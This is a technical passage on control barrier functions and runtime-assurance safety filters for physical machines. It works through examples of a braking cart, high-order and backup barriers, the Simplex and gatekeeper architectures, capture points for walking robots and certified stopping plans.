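At a given state, f, g, h and ∇h are just numbers, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. A filter can therefore look for the command closest to the one that the nominal controller wants, which this section writes as k(x):

minimise ½|u − k(x)|²  subject to  ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a *quadratic program*, a quadratic objective with linear constraints, and standard software can solve small ones in every control cycle. With one barrier and no command limits, the solution has an explicit formula. If k(x) satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction along the direction ∇h · g that makes the two sides equal. A robot that drives towards a wall at an angle loses only the part of its velocity that points at the wall.

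For the cart, h = p − v²/(2a) with a = 2, and its rate of change is −v − (v/a)u. While the cart approaches the wall, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

When the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, h is 1. With α = 1, the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or more, which is half its full braking strength, even though it has twice the distance it needs to stop. With α = 4, the cart may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the most the motor can deliver, so the filter does not intervene.

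This h also works within the braking limit. Inside the region, αh/v is never negative, so full braking at −2 m/s² always satisfies the inequality, and the program has a solution at every state.

The theorem of Ames and colleagues also requires the filtered command to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the program's solution has this property. The cart's filtered command lacks this property at one state, when the cart stands still in contact with the wall. Because dh/dt is zero there whatever the command, the program would pass full acceleration into the wall, and as soon as the cart moved, no available braking would satisfy the condition. A cart that starts with h above zero never reaches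 this state, because h(t) stays at or above e^(−αt) h(0). A designer who doesn't want to rely on this can move the wall a centimetre closer in the model.

### What α changes

α does not change the region. On the boundary h = 0, and the rule for the moving cart is u ≤ −2 whatever α is. What changes is how early the filter acts. A cart that coasts at 2 m/s first meets resistance when αh/v falls below 1, which happens 1 + 2/α metres from the wall.

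| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 2 m and 2 m/s | Distance at which the filter starts to brake a coasting cart at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 m/s² | 3 m |
| 2 | 0 | 2 m |
| 4 | +2 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| 20 | +2 m/s² (motor limit) | 1.1 m |

As α grows, the filter behaves increasingly like a switch that brakes fully at the last moment. This interferes least with the nominal controller but leaves little room for delays or weak brakes. With a small α, the filter brakes early and gently, which makes the cart slow. If the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the wall, h shrinks like e^(−αt) and the cart approaches the wall without touching it.

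Singletary measured a similar trade-off on a six-joint robot arm working near an obstacle, using a barrier that accounts for the arm's energy. The part of the task near the obstacle took 5.79 seconds without a filter, and 10.07, 8.06 and 6.86 seconds with the barrier's gain set to 250, 500 and 1,500. The guarantee held at all three settings, but at the most cautious one, a gain of 250, that part of the task took 74% longer than without a filter.

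### High-order barriers

The distance itself, h = p, does not work as a barrier for the cart because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the command u, so the program has nothing to adjust. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before u appears, which is two here. The command is also missing from the first derivative of most constraints on a robot's position.

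A *high-order CBF* applies the barrier condition repeatedly. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define

ψ₀ = h,  ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀),  ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁),

and so on up to the relative degree m, where u appears. The filter enforces ψₘ ≥ 0. This keeps ψₘ₋₁ non-negative by the argument given above, which keeps ψₘ₋₂ non-negative, and so on down to h. The argument needs every function in the chain to be non-negative at the start. The region is therefore the intersection of all the sets ψ₀ ≥ 0 to ψₘ₋₁ ≥ 0, and *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that invariance holds only on this intersection.

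If all the functions αᵢ are linear, the result is the *exponential CBF*, which Nguyen and Sreenath introduced in 2016. Designers can choose its gains with pole-placement methods from linear control. Lyu and colleagues trace a similar idea to 2006 research on control that approaches a target without overshooting it. Ames and colleagues describe the use of exponential CBFs for a simulated walking robot, DURUS, on stepping stones. The robot's foot needs to be on a stone only at landing, but a barrier must hold at every moment. So they keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, with the circles arranged so that any path between them ends on the stone. Both constraints are on position and have relative degree two.

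The relative degree can also change from state to state. The better barrier h = p − v²/4 has relative degree one while the cart moves, but when the cart is at rest, the barrier's rate of change does not depend on u. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) therefore uses a weaker requirement, which allows the command to have no influence at some states.

### How the distance barrier goes wrong

For the cart with h = p and linear gains, ψ₁ = α₁p − v, and the filter's rule is

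u ≤ α₁α₂p − (α₁ + α₂)v.

With both gains set to 2, a cart at 1.1 metres and 2 m/s has ψ₁ = 0.2, so its state is inside the region. The rule requires an acceleration of 4.4 − 8 = −3.6 m/s², but the brakes can only give −2 m/s². The program therefore has no solution, even though the cart could stop in 1 metre, with 10 centimetres to spare.

When the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, ψ₁ = 0, which still counts as safe. The rule requires an acceleration of −8 m/s², and again the program has no solution. But this cart needs 4 metres to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The program therefore returns the same error whether or not the cart can still stop in time.

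This happens because the condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 requires p ≥ v/2, which grows linearly with speed, while the stopping distance, v²/4, grows quadratically. The two are equal at 2 m/s. Below that speed the condition excludes some carts that could stop in time, and above it the condition allows some that could not.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that a suitable command exists at every state in the region. If commands have no limits, that assumption is easy to satisfy because it can fail only at states where u drops out of the condition. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, observe that earlier work had largely considered systems with plenty of control authority. A barrier from that work may have a correct proof and still fail on a machine with limited braking force.

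### Remedies for command limits

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada dealt with the conflict in their cruise control by building the minimum braking distance into the barrier, as p − v²/4 does for the cart. Xiao and Belta point out that braking distances are hard to work out for machines with many state variables or nonlinear dynamics. They instead propose multiplying each αᵢ by a small penalty factor, so that the filter intervenes earlier and more gently.

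The cart's brakes limit how large the gain α₁ can be. On the edge of the region, where p = v/α₁, the rule requires braking of α₁v, whatever the value of α₂, and elsewhere in the region it requires less. With a top speed of 2 m/s and maximum braking of 2 m/s², α₁ can be at most 1. With α₁ = 1, the region is p ≥ v. The cart must then keep 2 metres away at 2 m/s, twice its stopping distance, and 1 metre away at 1 m/s, four times its stopping distance. The filter also needs a second barrier, 2 − v, to enforce the top speed.

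Xiao and Belta tested their penalties in simulation on a car that started at 20 m/s, 100 metres behind another car travelling at 13.9 m/s, and had to keep a gap of at least 10 metres. Its brakes could slow it at up to 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity. With linear functions, the car stayed within that limit at a penalty factor of 1, but with quadratic functions it needed a factor of 0.02. After 20 seconds, the gap was less than a millimetre from the minimum with linear functions and 13 metres above it with quadratic ones.

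These runs do not establish that the program always has a solution. Xiao and Belta left the braking limit out of the program and chose factors small enough that the simulated car stayed within it anyway. With linear functions and a factor of 1, a car that closes at 6 m/s with 6 metres to spare is on the edge of the certified region, where the rule requires 6 m/s² of braking but the brakes can provide only about 4 m/s². The simulated car never reached that state, but a guarantee for the region has to cover it.

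A different shape for α₁ does better than a smaller gain. If α₁(p) = 2√p, then ψ₁ = 2√p − v, and ψ₁ ≥ 0 is exactly p ≥ v²/4. On the edge, the rule asks for −2 m/s² and no more. So a high-order barrier on distance can reproduce the true braking region, but only for a designer who already knows the braking law. (The square root is not differentiable at zero, as Xiao and Belta's definition requires, so the last few millimetres would need a slightly different function.)

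Agrawal and Panagou try to find the smaller region systematically. Their *input-constrained CBF* starts with b₀ = h and computes

b₁(x) = min over allowed u of [db₀/dt + α₀(b₀)],

then b₂ from b₁ in the same way, and so on. The minimum means that b₁ assumes the worst command. If h = 0 and b₁ ≥ 0, then h can't fall whatever the controller does, so the machine can't leave through that part of the boundary. The designer stops at some bₙ and checks that, throughout the intersection of all the sets bᵢ ≥ 0, some allowed command satisfies the ordinary barrier condition for bₙ. If so, the intersection is invariant under the filter, limits included. For functions in which u does not yet appear, the minimum changes nothing and the construction reduces to a high-order CBF.

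The smallest example is dx/dt = x + u with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and the constraint x ≤ 2. At x = 2, the state grows by at least 1 per second under any command. The true limit for safety is x = 1, where u = −1 holds the state still. With α₀(h) = ch, one step gives b₁ = (2c − 1) − (c + 1)x. For c = 1, the new region is x ≤ 0.5, which is valid but smaller than necessary. For c = 2, it is x ≤ 1, which matches the true limit. For c = 3, it is x ≤ 1.25, and the final check fails because no command can hold the state at 1.25. The method thus detects a bad choice of α₀, but the designer still has to find a good one. For a machine with many state variables, checking every state is also a hard computation.

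Agrawal and Panagou apply the construction to a spacecraft rendezvous and to a car following another car. The following car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front and can brake at only a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If it is at its minimum following distance and more than about 4.4 m/s faster than the car in front, it violates the constraint even under full braking. Agrawal and Panagou use two steps of the recursion for this example, a number they say they chose arbitrarily.

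### Conflicts between several barriers

A robot among several obstacles usually has one barrier for each, so the program contains several inequalities. There may be no control input that satisfies all of them, even when each can be satisfied on its own.

Suppose the cart is 1.25 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, and a trolley that cannot brake follows 0.3 metres behind it at 3 m/s. The wall barrier is p − v²/4 as before. The trolley barrier is q − (3 − v)²/4, where q is the gap behind the cart, since the cart needs that much room to accelerate to the trolley's speed. With α = 1, the wall barrier requires u ≤ −1.75 and the trolley barrier requires u ≥ 1.9. Each barrier is valid by itself, but no u satisfies both. The intersection of two controlled invariant sets need not be controlled invariant, although their union always is. In this example the intersection is not, because the trolley will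 pin the cart against the wall whatever the cart does.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, merge the barriers into one with a *soft minimum*. Its usual form is

h = −(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρh₁) + e^(−ρh₂)),

a smooth function that is always slightly less than the smaller of h₁ and h₂. If both are 0.5 and ρ = 10, the merged value is 0.43. The program then has a single inequality. Rabiee and Hoagg treat command limits in the same way. They make the command part of the state and let the filter choose how it changes, so that "u may not exceed 2" becomes one more barrier, 2 − u. These barriers have a lower relative degree than the ones for obstacles, and their construction accommodates the difference. They demonstrate it on a wheeled ground robot.

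Merging the barrier functions cannot produce a safe command where none exists. For the cart and the trolley, the merged function would fail the test for a CBF. This is still an improvement, because the designer learns of the conflict while checking the function rather than when the program fails with the trolley 30 centimetres away.

### Deadlock

A filter can also keep a robot safe by stopping it permanently. For example, suppose a robot in the plane follows velocity commands, dx/dt = u, and its goal is at (3, 0). The nominal command is the vector from the robot to the goal. An elliptical obstacle centred on the origin, 2 metres thick and 8 metres wide, lies between the robot and the goal, and the barrier is h = x₁² + x₂²/16 − 1.

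At the point (−1, 0), on the near side of the obstacle, the nominal command is (4, 0), which would drive the robot straight into the obstacle. The barrier condition there is u₁ ≤ 0, and the closest command that satisfies it is (0, 0), so the robot stops. If something pushes it a metre sideways along the edge, the filtered command moves it back towards the same point at about 0.74 m/s. Changing α makes no difference, because the barrier condition does not depend on α where h = 0.

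Whether such a point traps the robot depends on the obstacle's shape. With a round obstacle 2 metres across, the robot also stops at (−1, 0) if it arrives exactly head-on, but any slight sideways push sends it around the obstacle to the goal. The ellipse, however, is so flat on the near side that moving along its edge in either direction first takes the robot further from the goal. The robot never takes this detour because the program optimises only the current control input.

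The problem also affects the version of the program that includes the task itself. Ames and colleagues describe the goal by a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and solve

minimise ½uᵀHu + cδ²  subject to  dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + δ  and  dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The matrix H and the number c set the relative weights in the objective, and γ is an increasing function that sets how fast V should fall. The slack δ relaxes the requirement that V fall, so that it never conflicts with the barrier. At a deadlock, δ is large enough that V need not fall at all. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) showed that programs of this kind can create stable resting points away from the goal, and proposed an extended program that avoids them on the boundary of the safe region. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order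 Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) cites later work that also found limit cycles, in which the machine circles forever, and unbounded motions.

Another published approach computes a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the filtered controller provably reaches the goal. In practice, a path planner that sends the robot around the obstacle will often be enough, because the deadlock arises only when the nominal command points into the obstacle. None of these failures breaks the safety guarantee, which doesn't cover whether the robot reaches its goal. Failing to arrive is an inconvenience for a delivery robot, but the filter for an aircraft that can't stop in mid-air would need constraints that rule out states with no way forward.

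### What a barrier function leaves to the designer

A valid CBF supplies the region, h ≥ 0, and a rule for every command inside it. To establish validity, the designer has to show that at every state in the region, some allowed command satisfies the condition. The program cannot show this because it only checks the current state. The methods for computing regions can supply a suitable h. Ames and colleagues describe a sum-of-squares search for h with a fixed controller, and cite earlier work that used sum-of-squares programs to compute a CBF for lane keeping and cruise control. They also define h(x) as the smallest margin along a trusted evasive manoeuvre that starts at x, an idea that leads to backup CBFs. For the approaching cart under full braking, this gives p − v²/4 again. Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as h, but then they have to verify the network.

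The rule for commands limits what the nominal controller may do next but does not specify a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, so it is not quite a recovery action. This hardly matters for the cart's barrier, because full braking always satisfies the rule. But if nobody has checked a barrier against the command limits, the filter may pass a series of acceptable commands and then find no solution, and the program contains no plan for that case.

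The basic CBF condition doesn't account for disturbances, because it computes dh/dt from the model. If the floor slopes towards the wall, a cart braking fully on the region's boundary will leave the region even though the filter still calculates dh/dt = 0. Robust CBFs add a margin for the largest disturbance within a stated bound. The proof also assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, but digital filters hold each command for a fixed interval, which is a tenth of a second in Xiao and Belta's simulation.

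The barrier condition accounts for a resource such as fuel only if the designer includes it. When the gas-jet cart is 10 metres from the wall at 2 m/s with too little gas to stop, its barrier value is still 9, well above zero, and the filter passes a command to coast. The quadratic program minimises the change to the current command, regardless of how much gas is left. Energy CBFs include the remaining charge or fuel in the state, so that h can fall as the supply runs down.

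## The recovery action and the set it must reach

A barrier function limits commands but does not supply a recovery manoeuvre, so the designer still has to prepare one that ends somewhere safe. Braking a cart meets this requirement because a parked cart stays parked. An aircraft that turns away from a mountain is still flying afterwards and could be heading towards another. A computer can simulate only a finite stretch of motion, so the proof needs the manoeuvre to end in a set of states where the machine stays safe after the simulation ends.

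### The backup set and the region around it

This is the *backup set* S₀, a small invariant region inside the constraint set C. The *backup controller* π carries out the recovery action, taking the machine to S₀ and keeping it there. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup sets as seeds of safety, because small invariant regions are much easier to find than large ones and each implies a larger region.

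Let φ(t; x) be the state that the machine reaches if it starts at x and follows π for t seconds. The larger region is

R = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and φ(T; x) ∈ S₀ },

all the states from which the backup controller reaches the backup set within T seconds without leaving C. R is invariant under π. If a machine in R follows π for one second, the rest of its simulated path still lies in C and still ends in S₀, and π holds it there for the extra second at the end. A longer T gives a larger region.

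The parking controller from the discussion of ellipsoids, which steers the cart to a point 1 metre from the wall, is an example of a backup controller. Its backup set is the invariant disc (p − 1)² + v² ≤ 1. A cart 2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s is far outside the disc, but if the parking controller takes over there, the cart enters the disc after about 0.9 seconds and never comes closer to the wall than 0.3 metres, so that state belongs to R. A cart at 1 metre with the same velocity is not in R, because the parking controller eases off the brakes too early and the cart hits the wall. Full braking would have stopped it in time, so a different backup controller would give a larger region.

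The filter needs only one simulation to test a state, whatever the shape of R. For a machine with 13 state variables, that means integrating 13 equations, whereas a grid would need 10²⁶ cells. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer. They also note that the simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so the machine might leave C between them. If the checks are a tenth of a second apart, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels a metre between them, and the simulation could miss a pole in its path. Shorter time steps or a margin around each obstacle solve this.

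### The Simplex architecture

The oldest of the three main designs switches between two controllers. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in *The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades* (1998). It was meant to let engineers install new control software on a running system before they could fully trust it. The new controller runs alongside a simpler one that the engineers have verified. Like the filter that stopped the cart 5 centimetres from the wall, a decision module passes the new controller's commands only while they keep the machine in the region that the simpler controller can handle.

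Simplex requires no optimisation, and the parts that need a proof are small. But the command can jump from coasting to full braking within one cycle, and the task controller can never leave the verified region, even when a brief excursion would be harmless.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) relaxes the second restriction. It lets the task controller leave the region if the controller first supplies a sequence of commands that leads back. The assurance software simulates the sequence. If the simulation ends in the region, the software applies the first command and stores the rest. If the task controller cannot supply a valid new sequence in the next cycle, the software runs the stored commands and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently.

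### Backup control barrier functions

A *backup CBF* changes the task command as little as possible instead of replacing it. In each cycle the filter simulates the backup controller, differentiates the result and constrains the command.

Under full braking, the cart's simulated distance from the wall after s seconds is p − vs + s², until the cart stops at s = v/2.

Differentiation shows how the prediction would change if the current state were slightly different. A cart that starts a metre further back is a metre further back at every later moment, and one that starts 1 m/s faster is s metres closer to the wall after s seconds. In general, these sensitivities form a matrix Q(s) = ∂φ(s; x)/∂x. It starts as the identity matrix and follows dQ/ds = A(s)Q, where A(s) is the derivative of the backup dynamics at the predicted state. For 13 state variables, this adds 169 equations to the simulation,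 which is still a small computation.

The filter then applies the barrier condition to the predicted margin at each future moment. If the machine follows the backup controller, every prediction comes true and no margin changes. If it does anything else, some margins may shrink, but none faster than α times its size. For the cart, the condition is

s(u + 2) ≤ α(p − vs + s²)  for every s up to the stop.

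With α = 1, p = 2 metres and v = 2 m/s, the prediction for half a second ahead allows any u up to 0.5 m/s². The prediction for the stop, one second ahead, requires u ≤ −1 m/s². The barrier p − v²/4 gave the same limit, but here the braking law came from the simulation and did not have to be derived. Full braking makes the left side of the condition zero, so it satisfies the condition everywhere in R.

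The same argument works for other machines, since a backup controller that respects the motor limits always satisfies the conditions along its own path. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the full quadratic program, which also requires the path to end inside the backup set. In practice, the program enforces the conditions at a finite number of moments along the predicted path.

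The idea goes back at least to *An Online Approach to Active Set Invariance* (2018), which used sensitivities along a backup trajectory to keep a system where it could still reach its backup set. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) note that the backup controller need never run, because it serves to certify that the system can still reach safety. They tested a related filter on two quadrotors that had to avoid each other. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, a version that needs no gradients was light enough to run on a 10-gram microcontroller, and it kept a remotely piloted drone inside its permitted area at more than 100 km/h.

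### gatekeeper

The first two designs test a recovery that begins now or one cycle from now. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) lets the recovery begin later. The algorithm sits between the planner, which proposes a path for the task, and the controller that follows it. In each round, it builds *candidate trajectories*, which follow the plan up to some switching time and the backup controller after that. A candidate is valid if it stays in C until it reaches the backup set. The algorithm picks the valid candidate with the latest switching time as the *committed trajectory*, which the machine follows. If no candidate is valid, the machine stays on its current committed trajectory.

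Suppose the cart rolls down a corridor at 2 m/s and its sensor shows 3 metres of clear floor. The plan is to keep coasting. A trajectory that coasts for one second and then brakes takes exactly 3 metres, so the cart commits to it. Half a second later the sensor shows another metre of clear floor, and the cart commits to a new trajectory that again starts braking one second ahead. If dust blocks the sensor instead, no trajectory that brakes later is valid, so the cart coasts for the remaining half second, brakes, and stops at the end of the original 3 metres.

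The proof is by induction over the rounds. The claim is that in every round the committed trajectory is safe for all future time.

The machine must start with one such trajectory, for example by being parked. If gatekeeper finds a valid candidate in a later round, it has checked the motion up to the backup set, and the backup controller keeps the machine in that set from then on. The new trajectory is therefore safe for all time, although gatekeeper checked only a finite stretch of it. If no candidate is valid, the machine continues on a trajectory that was already safe for all time, so the rest of it is safe too. In both cases the claim holds for the next round. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) uses the same two cases for a version that also limits an expendable resource.

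The second case works only if floor that the machine has checked and found clear stays clear. Agrawal and colleagues require the perceived safe set to lie inside the true one both when it is perceived and at all later times. For a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire, they meet this requirement by assuming that the fire spreads at its maximum rate in every direction. The proof also assumes that the machine can follow its committed trajectory. Their full version adds margins for disturbances and errors in the estimated state.

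In their simulations, gatekeeper ran roughly 3 to 10 times as fast as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem for the trajectory every cycle. They also flew quadrotors through unmapped surroundings, using gatekeeper to filter a human pilot's commands.

In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulated three aircraft that fly in formation past 24 weapon engagement zones and cannot slow below 80% of top speed. The leader's path is planned in advance and avoids every zone, so it serves as the backup set. A follower whose own path would enter a zone joins the leader's path instead. With gatekeeper, no aircraft entered a zone, and the computation took 3.6 seconds in total. A CBF program took 9.5 seconds and a general trajectory optimiser took 303 seconds, and both let aircraft into the zones. The CBF result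 is weak evidence about CBFs in general, because nobody had shown that the functions in the program were valid barriers. The study also leaves out collisions between the aircraft, which matter because the recovery action sends them all onto the same path. The backup set is safe only until the leader's path ends.

### The price of a later switch

Kim and colleagues compared gatekeeper with backup CBFs and with *model predictive shielding*, which is gatekeeper restricted to a switch one cycle ahead. In one simulation, a robot limited to 1.5 m/s has to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s. The backup set consists of the goal and a side pocket where the robot can hide.

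| Filter | Share of time steps with the task command unchanged | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes |

The first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot retreated there once and then drove to the goal. Checking all the switching times in parallel took an average of 1.3 milliseconds per decision, about the same as model predictive shielding.

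This advantage has a drawback that the percentages don't measure. Whenever gatekeeper accepts a plan that model predictive shielding rejects, a retreat one cycle later would fail, so for a time the robot is safe only if it keeps following the plan. The filter must therefore store the plan and make the robot follow it, because the check no longer applies if a neural network produces a different command on the next cycle. Pressing an emergency stop during that time could leave the robot standing in front of the obstacle.

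### Hovering, circling and orbiting

All three designs need a backup set. Agrawal and colleagues call this requirement gatekeeper's primary limitation, since some robots and surroundings may not have such a set. Whether a place is safe to wait in depends on the robot.

A quadrotor among fixed obstacles can brake to a hover and stay there while its battery lasts. For long missions, *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the area around the charging station as the backup set. Hovering doesn't work near a spreading wildfire. Agrawal's group instead have the drone fly directly away faster than the fire can spread, so the backup set moves outwards.

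A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving, but it can circle. Suppose its tightest turn at 20 m/s has a radius of 40 metres, and its recovery action is always a left turn. It needs 40 metres of clearance if it is heading straight at a cliff, but 80 if it is flying parallel to a cliff on its left, because the circle first carries it towards the rock. In that case, a right turn would need no extra room. A filter that checks both circles never needs more than 40 metres.

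A spacecraft (the chaser) can keep its distance from another (the target) without thrust by following a suitable orbit. Hobbs and colleagues derive such orbits from the standard equations for motion relative to a target in a circular orbit. Let x₁ be the chaser's distance from the target in the direction away from the Earth, x₂ its distance along the orbit, and n the angular speed of the orbit. If dx₁/dt = nx₂/2 and dx₂/dt = −2nx₁, the chaser moves around the target on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. For a 90-minute orbit and an ellipse whose closest point is 100 metres from the target, the chaser moves at between 12 and 23 centimetres per second relative to the target.

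The set of safe orbits has no thickness, so even the slightest error in these velocities takes the chaser out of it. By the same equations, an error of 1 cm/s along the orbit moves the ellipse by about 160 metres per revolution, possibly towards the target. Hobbs and colleagues recommend either a controller that pulls the chaser back to the set or a thicker invariant region around it.

### Walking robots and capture points

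Cutting the power is a reasonable recovery action for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot that loses power falls over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* therefore argues that humanoids should be able to slow down, reroute or pause instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop, which suits the fixed arms that current standards were written for.

Whether a walking robot can still save its balance depends on its *capture point*, a concept that Pratt and colleagues introduced in 2006. In the simplest model, the body is a single mass at constant height z on legs without weight. Let y be its horizontal position and c the point where the foot presses on the floor. The robot can move c anywhere under the foot by shifting its weight. The body then falls away from c like an upside-down pendulum:

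d²y/dt² = ω²(y − c),  with ω = √(g/z),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. The capture point is ξ = y + (dy/dt)/ω, and it moves according to dξ/dt = ω(ξ − c). If ξ lies under the foot, the robot can press exactly there. The capture point then stays where it is, and the body comes to rest above it. These states form a controlled invariant set and can serve as the backup set for a standing robot.

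If ξ lies beyond the foot, the robot has to step, and the distance from c to ξ grows by a factor of e^(ωt) before the new foot lands. Take a robot with its mass 1 metre above the floor and its toe 12 centimetres in front of its ankle. While the body is above the ankle, a push sets it moving forward at 0.8 m/s. The capture point is now 26 centimetres ahead of the ankle, so the robot can't recover without a step. If the step takes 0.4 seconds and the robot leans on its toe during that time, the capture point moves to 59 centimetres ahead of the ankle. A robot that can place its new toe 60 centimetres ahead of that ankle can just recover.

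After a push to 0.9 m/s, the capture point moves to 71 centimetres and one step is not enough. A second step of the same length and duration lets the robot recover, because its toe reaches 108 centimetres when the capture point has only reached 97. Koolen and colleagues later classified states by the number of steps that recovery takes. For a walking robot, this number takes the place of the cart's stopping distance, but the floor must be clear wherever the feet have to land. The model leaves out the swing of the arms and torso, which can help a little.

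### Exit states that someone has approved

Even a machine that can stop anywhere may create a new hazard by stopping. A self-driving car that halts in the fast lane is not safe there, and a crane that stops halfway leaves its load hanging over whoever is below. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the same point about industrial robots that lose permission to continue in the middle of an action. Physical actions are not atomic, meaning that a robot cannot cancel one halfway as if it had never begun.

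Gill-Lakhowal asks automation teams to define approved exit states in advance. Some plants may already have them in the standards for packaging machines and batch processes, or in the positions valves take when power fails, but teams need to check which actions those exit states cover. They should also record who approved each exit state and how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors. They test the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and checking whether the robot behaves as planned.

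An approved exit state is a backup set that people have agreed on. Since permission can end at any moment, every state along the task must lie in the region of at least one exit. The robot in the hallway would fail this halfway along, unless the approved exit was to finish the run.

### Plans that include a certified stop

A planner can also build the stop into the plan from the beginning. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) presents such a planner, GeoDiff. It certifies a plan only if the robot's whole body clears the obstacles despite bounded errors, braking is safe wherever the plan allows it, and every position and heading in which the robot might come to rest lies within the goal. An emergency stop on the way counts as safe but not as reaching the goal.

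If only the last condition fails, the planner tries to shift the final stretch of the path. For example, the goal may be a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres, and braking errors may leave the robot anywhere from 1 to 6 centimetres past its centre, with another centimetre of uncertainty in every direction. Ending the path between 2 and 5 centimetres earlier would put all these positions inside the circle. If the stopping points were spread over more than 8 centimetres, no shift would help. After a shift, GeoDiff checks the altered plan again in full, since the robot may now pass closer to a wall.

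Zheng and colleagues tested GeoDiff on 139 tasks drawn from real floor plans. A rectangular robot, 90 by 62 centimetres, had to pass through a doorway, turn and stop within 5 centimetres of its goal. With 15 seconds to plan, GeoDiff certified 61 tasks. A version with the same stopping condition, but without the shifts or the reuse of earlier calculations, certified 44. The best conventional planner found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of those routes led to a certificate after conversion to the required format. Loosening the tolerance to 15 centimetres raised GeoDiff's total to 102, while cutting the planning time to 5 seconds at the original tolerance lowered it to 20. A task without a certificate may still be safe, because the planner may simply not have found a proof in time. A robot that relies on certificates would nevertheless have to stay where it was.

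They also simulated robots that followed the certified routes. These robots collided twice in 710 runs, while robots with a conventional navigation system collided 36 times. The comparison is biased towards the certified routes, because 10 of the 28 floor-plan tasks had no certificate and so no route to follow. The two collisions do not contradict the theorem, because the controller followed only the route, not the complete certified motion.

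## When to hand over to the recovery action

A recovery action helps only if it starts in time. A filter can mix a little of the recovery action into the task controller's commands as danger approaches, or leave those commands unchanged and then switch completely to the recovery action.

### Blending and switching

Barrier-based filters, including the backup CBF, blend in the recovery action, while Simplex and gatekeeper switch to it. Suppose the cart is coasting towards the wall at 2 m/s from 3 metres away. If a filter switches to full braking at the last moment, the cart is within 10 centimetres of the wall after 1.7 seconds. With the barrier p − v²/4 and α = 1, braking starts immediately but gently, and the cart takes 3.0 seconds to get that close. A larger α would reduce the difference.

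Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches on a mass that moves along a line. The switching filters jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the optimising filters intervened gradually. One switching filter, which relied on a simulated recovery, let the mass violate the constraint, and the group suggests a buffer around the switching region.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) found that switching and optimisation both kept a simulated docking safe. It recommends switching when computing power is scarce, and optimisation for operational use, because optimisation interferes less with the task controller and handles several constraints better. But a blend that changes each command only slightly may interfere for much longer. On the cart, the switch takes away all control for the last second, while the barrier takes away some control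 for the whole trip. A passenger would probably prefer the barrier, while a racing team would probably prefer the switch.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, add that optimising filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth. To enlarge the region to which Simplex confines the task controller, they prepare several recovery controllers, work out at run time where each is safe, and allow switching between them during a recovery.

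### What a late switch and an early switch cost

On a level floor, a coasting cart that switches to the recovery action exactly 1 metre from the wall stops just as it reaches the wall. On the floor that slopes towards the wall, it needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. Switching at 1.25 metres prevents the crash but ends the coasting an eighth of a second earlier. On a level floor, this earlier switch has no benefit and leaves the cart 25 centimetres short of the wall.

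A single switch is easy to optimise because its time is the only unknown. Agrawal and Panagou prove that if the planner has the best backup trajectory from every point of the plan, searching over the switching time alone solves the whole trajectory problem. If the backup trajectories are adequate but not optimal, the answer is still safe but may not be optimal.

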